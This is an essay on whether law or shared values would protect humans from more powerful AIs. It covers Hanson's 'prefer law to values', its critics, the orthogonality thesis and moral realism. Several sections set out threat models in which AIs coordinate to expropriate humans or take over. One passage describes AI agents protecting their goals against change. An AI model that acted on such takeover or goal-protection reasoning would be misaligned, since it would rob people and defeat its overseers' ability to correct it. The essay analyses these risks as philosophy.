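In 2009 Hanson asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop around the same time, some two dozen experts were willing to accept far more impressive robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson argued in a post called "Prefer Law To Values" that both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

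### Choosing a country

Suppose you have to leave your country and pick another. Hanson thinks you would want to live near people you know and like, find buyers for your skills, get good things cheaply, and be safe from robbery and murder. If you were retiring, you would care less about the demand for your skills, but just as much about the rest. He doubts that you would look for a country whose people are short and sickly, or study how its citizens answer surveys about their values.

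He thinks we should choose robots in the same way. Until they are vastly more capable than we are, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, so that they make good partners. Once they far surpass us, we will be like retirees, with savings but little to sell. We will then mainly need them to respect our property, so that we could live comfortably on our small share, like the "ancients" in his 2008 post.

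Hanson allowed some exceptions. Immigrants who can vote might overturn the laws that protect you, and very unhappy ones might revolt. You have reason to prefer newcomers who don't share your taste for things that get crowded, such as hiking trails, but do share your taste in food, because shops will then stock more of what you like. You might also have "meddling preferences", meaning that you care directly about what other people value. Hanson thought peace and productivity would usually matter much more than any of this.

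Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, an April 2010 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run. To Hanson this sounded like the old fear of foreigners. He argued that contracts and treaties keep the peace between people who have little in common, provided they can understand each other and know what behaviour to expect. Shared tastes can even make things worse, since rich neighbours who also love the sea will outbid you for a house on the coast. When readers objected, Hanson added that he wasn't denying that robots' values make a difference, but thought that worrying about them distracts people from better precautions, such as having humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions.

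### What a trade requires

An atheist printer will print leaflets for a church for £200 or more, and the church will pay up to £300. If they agree on £250, each is £50 better off. Neither has to approve of the other's aims. They only need to be free to refuse and able to count on each other to deliver.

But suppose the printer also doesn't want more people going to church, and would give up £60 to keep the leaflets from existing. If nobody else will print them, taking the job leaves him £10 worse off than refusing it. If the shop next door would print them anyway, he may as well take the money, though he would still prefer a town with no church.

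The printer's wish to earn £50 is self-regarding, like Hanson's concern for how we and our heirs fare. The printer's wish for fewer churchgoers is impersonal, because it concerns what the world contains, regardless of who benefits. Hanson uses the pejorative term "meddling preferences" for what are mostly impersonal values. The usual calculation of the gains from trade leaves these values out.

### One per cent of a much larger economy

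Suppose that AIs help the world's output grow a thousandfold and that humans own 1 per cent of the new economy. Our income would then be ten times everything the world produces today. If the population stayed the same, the average person would be ten times as rich. The other 99 per cent of output would go to whatever the AIs want, which might be copies of themselves.

A person who cares only about herself should be delighted, and may not mind much about the other 99 per cent. Economists often assume that each tenfold rise in income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare. On that assumption, going from 100 units to 1,000 adds one step of welfare, and going from 100 units to owning the whole economy would add only three.

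Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness, friendship and music as possible will judge this outcome differently. If the AIs' projects are worth nothing and humans spend their income well, the world contains ten times as much of value as it does today, but only a hundredth of what it could have contained if the whole economy had served good ends. Yudkowsky's judgment that such futures are nearly worthless is based on the second comparison.

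The total also depends heavily on what the AIs do. If each unit they spend does 1/110 as much harm as each of ours does good, their 99,000 units cancel 900 of our 1,000, and the world is no better than it is now. If their lives are good in themselves, as some philosophers think they could be, the loss shrinks or disappears. Hanson could reasonably treat meddling preferences as minor when he was thinking about immigrants on hiking trails, but that is hard to do when the newcomers own nearly everything.

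Katja Grace drew much the same distinction in reply to Hanson. If two people both value sexual pleasure, each values their own, and unless they are dating, neither is affected if the other would rather play croquet. She agreed with Hanson that sharing values in this sense is useless. But the people he was criticising wanted an AI that cares about our pleasure, not one that values its own pleasure as we value ours. Grace thought this would in principle be far better than trade. She asked readers to compare what they gain by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if its "most heartfelt wish" were to please them.

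Grace still thought that law would, and should, get more attention than values, because people can check whether someone has followed a rule. If a company promises to make red paint cheaply, its customers may find out later that it did so by fouling a river. An inspector can check, with some effort, whether the company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but hardly anyone could tell whether its policy was the best one by some agreed set of values. Everyone except an AI's programmers would have the same difficulty judging the AI's conduct by such values. Grace made an exception for an AI that quickly becomes so powerful that only its programmers have any say, since its values might then matter most.

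Her argument gives people with impersonal values a reason to want good laws, but it doesn't make Hanson's future good by their standards. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan quotes Hanson's forecast that the few future humans who are not robots may well keep a high standard of living, while most creatures recognisably descended from us live near subsistence. A reader who identifies with the biological humans may find this reassuring, but one who counts every mind equally will care mainly about the poor majority. Yudkowsky raised a worse possibility in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He pointed out that a world can prohibit slavery only if it can stop people from doing certain things with their own computers. Otherwise an owner could run an enormous population of captive minds and defend it against all rescuers. A law that kept the peace between property owners would protect the owner from those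 rescuers.

### Why the strong might leave us our property

So far the example has assumed that humans keep their 1 per cent. Many of Hanson's readers doubted this, and he replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting his 1994 essay. In that essay he asked why short people don't get together one night and kill all the tall ones. He answered that they probably could, but some of their best friends are tall, and blond people might be killed next.

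Hanson gives several reasons why such massacres are rare between groups that live mixed together. Organising one is costly, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first massacre makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone else has something to fear. Victims with friends and business partners on the other side hear of the plan early, and can retaliate or suggest a different target. If robots gain power gradually, keep the law at each step and stay well integrated with us, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for us to exterminate retirees. He acknowledges that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as wars and slave revolts show, so he advises against banishing uploaded minds to space or treating them as property.

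In the example economy, whether the AIs left our property alone could depend on their fear of being next. If they seized our 1 per cent and divided it in proportion to what they already owned, each would become about 1 per cent richer. If the seizure also raised each AI's chance of losing everything in a later round by more than one percentage point, an AI that cared only about its expected wealth would do better to leave us alone. Humans would be safer with a small share than with a large one, since there would be less to take.

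Grace was at first sceptical that law would protect humans from uncaring AI, but partly came round in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two of the forces that hold the group together don't depend on human nature. Plotters risk punishment before they have enough allies, and anyone who joins a successful plot has to live with the precedent. Compassion also helps, but AIs may have none. Grace notes that the safety of retirees is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway. She suggests looking instead at criminals and hated minorities. She had not looked into it closely, but her impression was that they fare badly, though much better than they would without law.

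### The objection that AIs could leave us out

Yudkowsky thinks the AIs would have very little to fear from the precedent. In a comment quoted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he said that advanced AIs could watch all their investments at once and inspect their advisers' source code, so they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". If a single AI got far enough ahead, it would not need to coordinate with anyone. He illustrated its choice with a payoff of 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe.

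He and Nate Soares develop the objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and other farmers still do business with him. Similarly, AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. They might read each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted, but humans would be too slow and ignorant to take part. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey decisions the mice make by running across a board. Few people would expect that arrangement to last, though nobody can say when it would end.

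Guive Assadi defends a position close to Hanson's in *The case for AI property rights*. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust American property rights afterwards. He doubts that AIs could read each other's minds as easily as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He adds that if AIs built an enforcer together, one side could hide a back door in it. As for the hens, he cites Grace's view that the main reason we don't trade with animals such as ants is that we can't talk to them, whereas AIs can talk to us.

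The Alaskan example shares the weakness Grace found in the retiree example, because most Americans regard Alaskans as people like themselves. The point about talking explains why we might trade with AIs while we still have something to sell, but a human living on savings also needs AIs to see robbing a human as the same kind of act as robbing an AI.

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI outgrows everybody else, if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. He adds that the Europeans who reached Tasmania around 1800 may have gained by taking everything. They had far better technology and found no authorities to negotiate with, and the native population lost its land and nearly all its people. He infers that the danger is greatest when a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs meets ours suddenly. Grace had reached a similar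 conclusion, arguing that a clear line between humans and AIs makes it easy for the AIs to join forces without conspiring and to believe that only humans will be robbed. She would rather have a wide variety of robots and human–robot mixtures, all under the same laws.

### Giving AIs a stake in the law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict likely because it gives AIs nothing to lose. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can, but they warn that this is "not a panacea". Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. His own version does not, so it could still apply to humans who own property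 but cannot sell their labour.

An AI's property gives it a reason to defend the law only while it still owns that property. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman described a server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who earn barely enough to rent their hardware. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and the law allows the owner to evict them, which kills them. Shulman doubted that they would go quietly, and thought that other ems who expected the same fate might join them. If the Alices are docile enough to accept eviction, someone could use similarly docile ems to take over the world. If they aren't, the owners of capital, including the human retirees, will probably lose it. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because his retirees' income depends on the same law that allows the owner to evict the Alices.

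Hanson had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of an em economy. Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that ems would think fast enough to live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing our property, the chance for the year would be about 40 per cent. (Over a hundred generations, it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent.) Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two.

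Caplan's figure assumes that the risk never falls. If it halved with each generation, the total risk could never exceed 1 per cent. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that courts could reduce the risk by strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts for everyone, until the practice was so well established that descendants would be afraid to break it in case other contracts broke down too. He admits that this might fail, but thinks it far easier and safer than trying to prove that no AI, including those built by other AIs, will ever have values we dislike.

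But humans could lose their wealth without anyone breaking a contract. One of Hanson's readers imagined a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal, and to charge the market price for oxygen to any new creature that needs it. The same reader noted that a burst of inflation could wipe out old savings. Hanson's original post made an exception for voters overturning the law, but such losses could happen with hardly any need to overturn it.

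No part of this dispute depends on metaethics. A moral realist and an anti-realist can calculate the same gain from a trade and the same risk of robbery, and a retiree can want her pension without a theory of what makes it good. But Hanson's argument doesn't establish what the AIs' 99 per cent is worth, or how much that should count against our own comfort. For example, a retiree whose adopted country turns cruel may get her pension on time and still think something terrible has happened.

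## If moral truths are objective, would alien minds find and follow them?

Many people hope that if successor minds have alien values, those values will be temporary. They think that if some things really are right and others wrong, minds far cleverer than ours will find out which, just as they will find out more physics, and will behave accordingly. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper that argues against this hope, treats it as an instinct and challenges philosophers who share it to supply arguments.

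Such an argument needs four premises: independent moral truths exist, our successors will discover them, the discovery will move them to act, and we could welcome those truths. The fourth is needed because we would not be reassured to learn that a machine had excellent reasons for killing us.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Confident reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 90% | 50% |
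| Successors discover them | 90% | 70% |
| The discovery moves them to act | 90% | 40% |
| We could welcome the truths | 90% | 60% |
| All four together | 66% | 8% |

The figures are invented, but they show how quickly the product falls. Someone who finds every step very likely should still think the argument has about a one in three chance of failing. Even if it fails, the future need not be bad, since successors might treat us well out of affection, habit or fear of the law.

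Moral realism says that there are objective moral truths, but it doesn't by itself imply that alien minds would find or follow them. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist can agree that human values differ too much ever to converge, and disagree only about whether one set of them is true. A realist who accepts that human values won't converge has no reason to expect intelligent minds to arrive at the true ones.

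### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once relied on this argument. In posts from autumn 2008, he recalled believing as a teenager in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. He was ready to accept its verdict, though he admitted that he didn't know what morality ultimately was. He reasoned that if nothing was right, no choice could be a mistake, so he could ignore that possibility and plan as though there were moral truths for the machine to find.

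This reasoning leaves out the possibility that things matter and a superintelligence doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had confused what is right with what would persuade every possible mind. He gave up the view after he began working around 2000 on how to give an AI a morality and had to think about what would make a program care about anything.

By 2008 he also doubted that he would obey an external morality if he found one. In a post titled "The Moral Void", he imagines a stone tablet inscribed with a command to kill people. He asks readers what they would have wanted the tablet to say, and suggests that they do that instead. Most of us would ignore the command to kill, but a slave owner could use the same advice to ignore a command to free his slaves. A realist could add that a moral truth isn't an order. If killing people were right, something about killing them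 would have to make it right, and we would want to know what. Still, many people who promise to follow objective morality whatever it requires are probably assuming that its requirements are decent.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the point about indifferent machines into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A mind could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

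Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, a mind might be superb at planning but lack whatever further kind of rationality it takes to appreciate a moral truth.

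David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate a little but be outweighed by a stronger desire. A highly intelligent mind might lack the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a mind so strange that it had nothing we would call beliefs and desires.

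*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the main philosophical objection. Suppose some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent minds hold more true beliefs. Then a sufficiently intelligent mind would have to acquire certain goals and give up others. If some of these beliefs are moral, a superintelligent torturer might be impossible. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that, contrary to what Bostrom says, self-motivating moral truths would leave a large part of his graph empty.

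Most realists can accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Externalists think that a person can sincerely judge stealing wrong and be no less inclined to steal. Internalists think that the judgment always brings some motivation, but they usually add "other things being equal", and for a paperclip maximiser other things would be far from equal. Bostrom has to be wrong only if moral knowledge produces a motive strong enough to override every other, and enough intelligence guarantees moral knowledge. Someone might defend the second claim by arguing that predicting human beings well requires understanding their moral thinking. But a con man can understand his victims' consciences very well and use that knowledge to rob them.

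The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that our successors will be indifferent to morality. Whether they will be depends a great deal on their origins. Bostrom thinks an em might inherit the original's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. An em copied from a conscientious woman would probably still want to do the right thing, and a moral discovery might change how she lives. It's much less clear why such a discovery would affect a machine whose makers never gave it that wish.

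A machine of that kind would also have a reason to keep its goals from changing. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can predict that a later version of itself with the goal of promoting justice will make fewer of them. Bostrom calls the protection of present goals "goal-content integrity" and expects many kinds of agent to pursue it. One exception he mentions is an agent that already has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

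### Wanting to do whatever is best

Two men give money to a food bank because they think it is the best thing they can do. A friend convinces both that malaria nets would do more good. One switches, while the other keeps giving to the food bank because he cared about feeding people in his town. Philosophers say that only the man who switched is trying to do good *de dicto*, that is, to do whatever turns out to be good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think that a near-best future is a narrow target, and that people are unlikely to hit it unless enough of them are trying to do good *de dicto*.

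They doubt that many people are. In their view, people mostly want more of the things they like, including power. Superintelligent advisers need not change this, because people can choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. Someone might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after a million years of ethical reflection, he would spend the money on strangers.

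Great wealth might help, because once people have everything they want for themselves, even those with a weak wish to do good could spend the rest on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the idea seriously but find little sign of it so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, since a person might want more and more galaxies as collector's items.

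Neither internalism nor externalism gives much assurance that our successors would find and follow moral truths. If externalists are right, successors could all learn the moral truth and do nothing about it, like people who agree that they should give more to charity and don't. If internalists are right, moral knowledge is more likely to change their behaviour, but this gives them a reason to avoid learning it, just as someone who suspects that a lecture on global poverty will persuade her to give away half her salary may stay at home.

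### Can minds like ours discover moral truths?

The comparison with physics suggests that discovering moral truths is the easy part. The philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Nearly everyone thinks that parents should look after their children. Ancestors who felt this way left more surviving descendants, and Street believes that natural selection has similarly shaped much of what we value. Realists then have to explain how these pressures relate to the independent moral truths they believe in.

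Realists might say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the moral truths. Street argues that relying on our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might reach the moral truths, but only by luck. Realists might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because the moral truths add nothing to the explanation. Seeing a cliff helps you survive because the cliff is really there, but feeding your baby helps your genes survive whether or not there is an independent truth that babies matter. According to Street, anti-realists avoid the dilemma because if value depends on our attitudes, there are no independent moral truths that evolution could have led us away from.

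Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies by considering whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution happened to give us roughly correct starting beliefs about value, even though it made us like pleasure for reasons unrelated to whether pleasure is good. If not, realists have good reason to be sceptics about value, but they would have had that reason without Darwin. Skarsaune concludes that evolution adds nothing to realists' worries about knowledge. This reply protects a realist who is already confident that pain is bad, but it gives her no way to persuade anyone who isn't.

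The same difficulty affects successor minds. Some process will have shaped their values too, such as competition, the market or a programmer's choices, and we can ask why that process would favour moral truth. Greater intelligence helps only if reasoning can correct a bad start. In mathematics it clearly can, since people once used their evolved brains to count goats and now use them to prove theorems about infinite sets. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we know some moral truths in the same way, through rational intuition, and believes history provides evidence for this.

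### The spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, points to a change in values across most of the world. In medieval Europe, people could be executed for stealing cabbages. The murder rate there has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. In 1804 the sitting vice-president of the United States, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards.

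Huemer says that these changes all move toward liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He doubts that culture alone can explain why so many societies moved the same way on so many issues, and biological evolution is too slow to do so. If liberalism is objectively correct and people can dimly perceive this, we would expect them to approach it over the centuries. He doesn't claim that most moral beliefs are knowledge or that moral knowledge comes easily.

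If Huemer is right, the comforting argument is much stronger. Humans would have discovered some moral truths and acted on them, often against their own interests, and cleverer minds could presumably do better.

Hanson replied in *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, that moral change doesn't look like rational learning. A doctor who knows that next week's tests will make her more confident of a diagnosis should be more confident already. For the same reason, a rational person's opinions should move unpredictably as evidence comes in, but Huemer describes a steady trend. Hanson also argues that people should learn from each other across borders, so learning can't explain why nations differ so much at any one time.

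Hanson prefers to explain the trend by wealth, and he says the choice between the two theories "isn't even close". Nations differ mainly in two sets of values, and one set closely follows average income. Richer nations hold more of these values, nations acquire them as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the values. Yet within a nation, richer people don't hold them more than poorer people do. Hanson thinks humans may simply be built so that their values change as their society gets rich.

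His point about steady trends is weaker than it looks, because real inquirers aren't ideally rational. According to a story the physicist Richard Feynman told, Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later results rose only gradually because experimenters distrusted any figure far from his. Their results followed a steady trend even though they were learning the truth. The evidence about wealth is harder to answer. A realist could say that wealth pays for schools and leisure, which help people see what is right. But then richer people within a nation should see it better than poorer people do, unless moral knowledge spreads regardless of income, as knowledge of germs does. If it spreads that easily, it is odd that it doesn't also spread between nations.

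### Self-interest and empathy

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) gives a longer history that does not appeal to moral truths. Our distant ancestors probably lived like chimpanzees, under a dominant male. Eventually the other men banded together and stopped anyone from ruling them. Nomadic hunter-gatherers still share their meat and refuse to take orders, though many groups have treated outsiders savagely. In one survey, war caused between 8 and 59 per cent of male deaths, depending on the society. Farming then made large armies possible, and societies with kings and generals destroyed or absorbed the rest. On this account, the modern trend toward liberalism is partly a return to this earlier equality.

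Cofnas names two causes of that return. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed and ordered about, so majorities push for better treatment whenever they have the power to. As life becomes safer, people also become more sensitive to violence and more inclined to sympathise with others. People can resent a beating without perceiving a moral truth. Sympathy has an evolutionary explanation, so Cofnas thinks beliefs based on it face the same challenge Street raised.

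Cofnas's account explains why liberal values have spread least in the treatment of foreigners, who can't vote. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought that their government spent too much on foreign aid, which takes less than 1 per cent of the federal budget, and only 6 per cent thought it spent too little. The account fits less well with growing concern for animals, who can't vote or protest, so Cofnas has to explain that concern by sympathy.

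Cofnas claims to have shown only that the spread of liberalism doesn't support realism. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, defends a form of realism based on enlightened self-interest. If moral truths concern what such self-interest requires, then people who pursue their interests over many generations could be discovering them. Even if Arvan is right, people worried about successor minds should find this kind of realism the least reassuring, because the enlightened self-interest of a very powerful machine might not require it to treat us well.

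On Cofnas's account, we shouldn't expect the trend to continue among successors, because it depends on weak people being able to organise and strong people being able to sympathise. Machines might face no resistance and feel no sympathy. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly point out that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise to resist. They add that someone could design digital minds to serve without complaint, and even to enjoy it, when the servitude was wrong.

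### Has the moral circle really expanded?

Huemer's argument also assumes that he has described the trend correctly. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, doubts the popular version of it, in which each age extends moral concern to more beings. In *The Narrowing Circle* he points out that modern people no longer give moral concern to many beings that once received it. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, brought gifts to the gods and respected the places where the gods lived. Modern Icelanders may mention the elves before a construction project, but they build anyway. He also lists fetuses, prisoners, graves and family estates, and notes that medieval courts sometimes tried and acquitted rats and insects.

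He argues that we overlook these cases because we call it progress when the circle widens, but when it narrows we say that there was nothing there. One reply is that there are no gods, so nobody has wronged them. That is fair, but if we discount moral changes that depend on factual beliefs, we have to discount some of the improvements along with the losses. C. S. Lewis observed that we don't deserve moral credit for no longer executing witches, since we have only stopped believing in them.

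Gwern also asks why, if we can predict the next step in moral progress, we haven't already taken it. Some people eat meat even though they think they know their grandchildren will condemn it. He suggests that ethics may lag behind the evidence, or that the pattern of moral progress may be partly an illusion, like a slightly edited random walk.

A further problem is that any generation looking back at history will see values moving toward its own, because its own values are the ones history led to. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a passage from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset and each sees the path of light on the water leading straight to her. If Germany had conquered Europe in the 1940s, Europeans might now be writing about the long rise of obedience.

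This is all consistent with the abolition of slavery being an improvement, which few of us can seriously doubt. But our confidence comes from thinking about slavery, and the direction of history adds little to it. Anyone who hopes that successor minds will discover moral truths needs evidence that some process leads toward them, and a trend that we judge by our own values is weak evidence.

### Convergence with and without moral truths

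Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely it is that most people with power will come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They call this "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational). They think it is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from guaranteed, because the true morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien.

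We might not be able to welcome the moral truths that our successors find. Suppose that pleasure is the only good thing, and that the most efficient way to produce it is a uniform bliss without friendships, projects or memories. Successors who learned this and acted on it would dismantle everything most of us care about, including us. In Carlsmith's story, Galaxy Joe's mirrors may be valuable too. A realist could say that we ought to welcome the successors' world, and she would be right if her view is correct. But that would not comfort people who hoped realism would protect the things they love.

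If there are no independent moral truths, the gap between what morality requires and what people want becomes smaller, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see less reason to expect agreement. Like the two Ruths, people could reach different values through reflection, with no independent truth to make those values converge. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, among a vast range that no human has ever had, and on which kinds of brain produce them with the fewest resources.

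Present agreement is weak evidence about whether different minds would reach the same moral views. Most people now want health, wealth and freedom from violence, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and disagreement may only appear once everyone has them. Two people who leave the same spot in any direction are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long they are on average ten times as far apart.

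Moorhouse and MacAskill think the middle position, that humans will converge on the same values but AIs will not, is less plausible than it looks. If something in the world leads minds toward the same values, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of pleasure, it should lead AIs and aliens there as well. If nothing does, shared human nature is probably too weak to bring people to exactly the same view, even if it keeps them closer to one another than to a machine.

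They are more hopeful about a future in which only a minority converges on the right view, because that minority could trade with everyone else. For example, a group that wants a comfortable life in the Milky Way could leave the other galaxies to a group that wants as much happiness as possible. Concentrated power, majority bans and threats could each ruin this outcome. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of arguments like these.

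### Moral arrogance

Realism can also support a more modest attitude to our descendants. If there are moral truths and we know few of them, perhaps we should not decide what later minds should want. In *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation* (2009), a book chapter on whether people will and should become more truthful, Hanson asks how far we should constrain our descendants to be like us, and attributes some of the conflict between generations to "moral arrogance". In *Truth and Human Nature*, a Bayesian Investor blog post about Hanson's paper, Peter (2005) explains that at least one side is overestimating its ability to know what is best.

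The question matters more as we gain power over later generations. Parents and schools have always shaped children's moral attitudes, Rini (2015) notes, but institutions can now steer people toward chosen defaults, and gene editing may eventually let us influence people far beyond our own children. Someone who would be embarrassed to have lived by her great-grandfather's views on women should hesitate to fix her own views in everyone's genes.

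But being unsure of our values doesn't give us a reason to accept whatever replaces them. Suppose a moral question has ten possible answers, only one of which is correct, and ours has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If our successors' values change at random, their answer will have a 10 per cent chance. If they investigate by a method that gets such questions right half the time, it will have a 50 per cent chance. Our uncertainty is therefore a good reason to defer to successors who investigate this way, but not to prefer values that changed at random.

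This is a problem for Hanson, who thinks that arguments seldom change values and that liberal values spread because of wealth rather than learning. If he is right, most future changes in values will not be discoveries, and humility gives us little reason to defer to them. If people have instead been learning moral truths, humility does give us a reason to defer to our descendants, but then Huemer is right about the history.

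Hanson's best reply would be that our own values came from the same kind of process. If ours are also no better than a random draw, they too have a 10 per cent chance of being right, and on average nothing is lost when others replace them. Street's dilemma pushes a realist toward this view. But few people can believe that their firmest convictions are no better than random. Someone who is nearly certain that torturing children is wrong, but much less certain about animals or digital minds, can accept change on those questions and resist it on torture. A charge of arrogance is much more plausible against someone who wants to settle every moral question in advance.

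Peter adds that some disagreement would remain even if both generations judged perfectly, because they want to benefit different beings. Neighbours can settle a conflict by one paying the other, but we can't negotiate with people who don't exist yet, particularly when our decision affects who will exist.

### Wrong forever

Realism seems to offer less comfort than people hope, and it can also make the prospect of alien successors more frightening. An anti-realist would hate a galaxy full of paperclips. A realist can also believe that the minds in charge of it are failing to do what they truly ought to do, and that they will go on failing indefinitely. If those minds have protected their goals against change, as Bostrom expects many of them to, no later generation will correct the failure.

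Successors could get stuck in other ways. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that some early decision might leave later generations unable to bring about a very good future even if they tried. Competition might determine the future without anybody choosing it. Or an idea might be so contagious that nearly everyone who considers it adopts it and stops looking further. A paperclip maximiser could know the moral truth and ignore it, but these successors might sincerely believe they were doing right and teach their mistake to their children.

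Human beings could make the same kind of permanent mistake. If the slaveholders of 1800 could have fixed their values in a machine that nobody could ever switch off, they would have thought it responsible to do so. A realist who thinks we are probably wrong about some equally serious matter should be almost as worried about people who would fix today's values. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid this by letting people's views develop. But it starts from human attitudes, so if humans would never come to endorse the moral truth, a machine that followed it would never act on that truth. Such a realist might prefer alien successors who were still looking for the truth over human descendants who had stopped.

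## If moral truths are not objective, are alien values as good as ours?

Someone who stops believing in independent moral truths may worry less about a galaxy full of paperclips. She may reason that if no values are correct, the paperclip maximiser's values are as good as hers, and she has no grounds for complaint if it wins.

### Why "no objective values" does not mean "equally good"

If nothing has objective value, no future is objectively better than another, but no two futures are objectively equal either. "Equally good" compares values just as "equally heavy" compares weights. Suppose a child asks her father whether the ghost in the attic weighs more than the ghost in the cellar. If he doesn't believe in ghosts, he can say that neither is heavier without implying that they weigh the same.

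If neither of two futures is objectively better, it doesn't follow that we should be indifferent between them, though people sometimes argue that it does. Indifference is itself an attitude. A grandmother who was indifferent between her grandchildren and a heap of paperclips would be willing to toss a coin to decide which to keep. The absence of moral truths doesn't support that attitude over love or horror. The argument for indifference needs a further premise, such as "only objective differences are worth caring about", which is itself a claim about what is worth caring about. If there are no objective values, that premise isn't objectively true, so an anti-realist is free to reject it. Nearly everybody does reject it. For example, people care whether their children like them without supposing that it matters objectively. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in *The Absurd* (1971), arguing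 that if nothing matters, that fact doesn't matter either.

Some people would care less if they stopped believing in moral truths, as a man who loses his faith may stop keeping the Sabbath. Their concern depends on that belief, but it doesn't follow that everyone who rejects moral truths ought to care less.

### What each kind of anti-realist can say

According to a simple form of subjectivism, when Maria calls something bad, she is reporting that she opposes it. If she calls a galaxy that a machine has turned into paperclips terrible, and the machine calls it splendid, both speak truly. Their statements don't contradict each other, although they still can't both use the same iron. Maria also doesn't have to say that the galaxy is bad only for her, because her attitudes can concern places she will never see and times long after her death.

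Maria can no longer say that the machine has overlooked something. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose values fit together perfectly and who wants above all to make other people suffer. Many subjectivists have to grant that this Caligula has good reason to torture people, given what he wants, but Maria can grant this and still lock him up.

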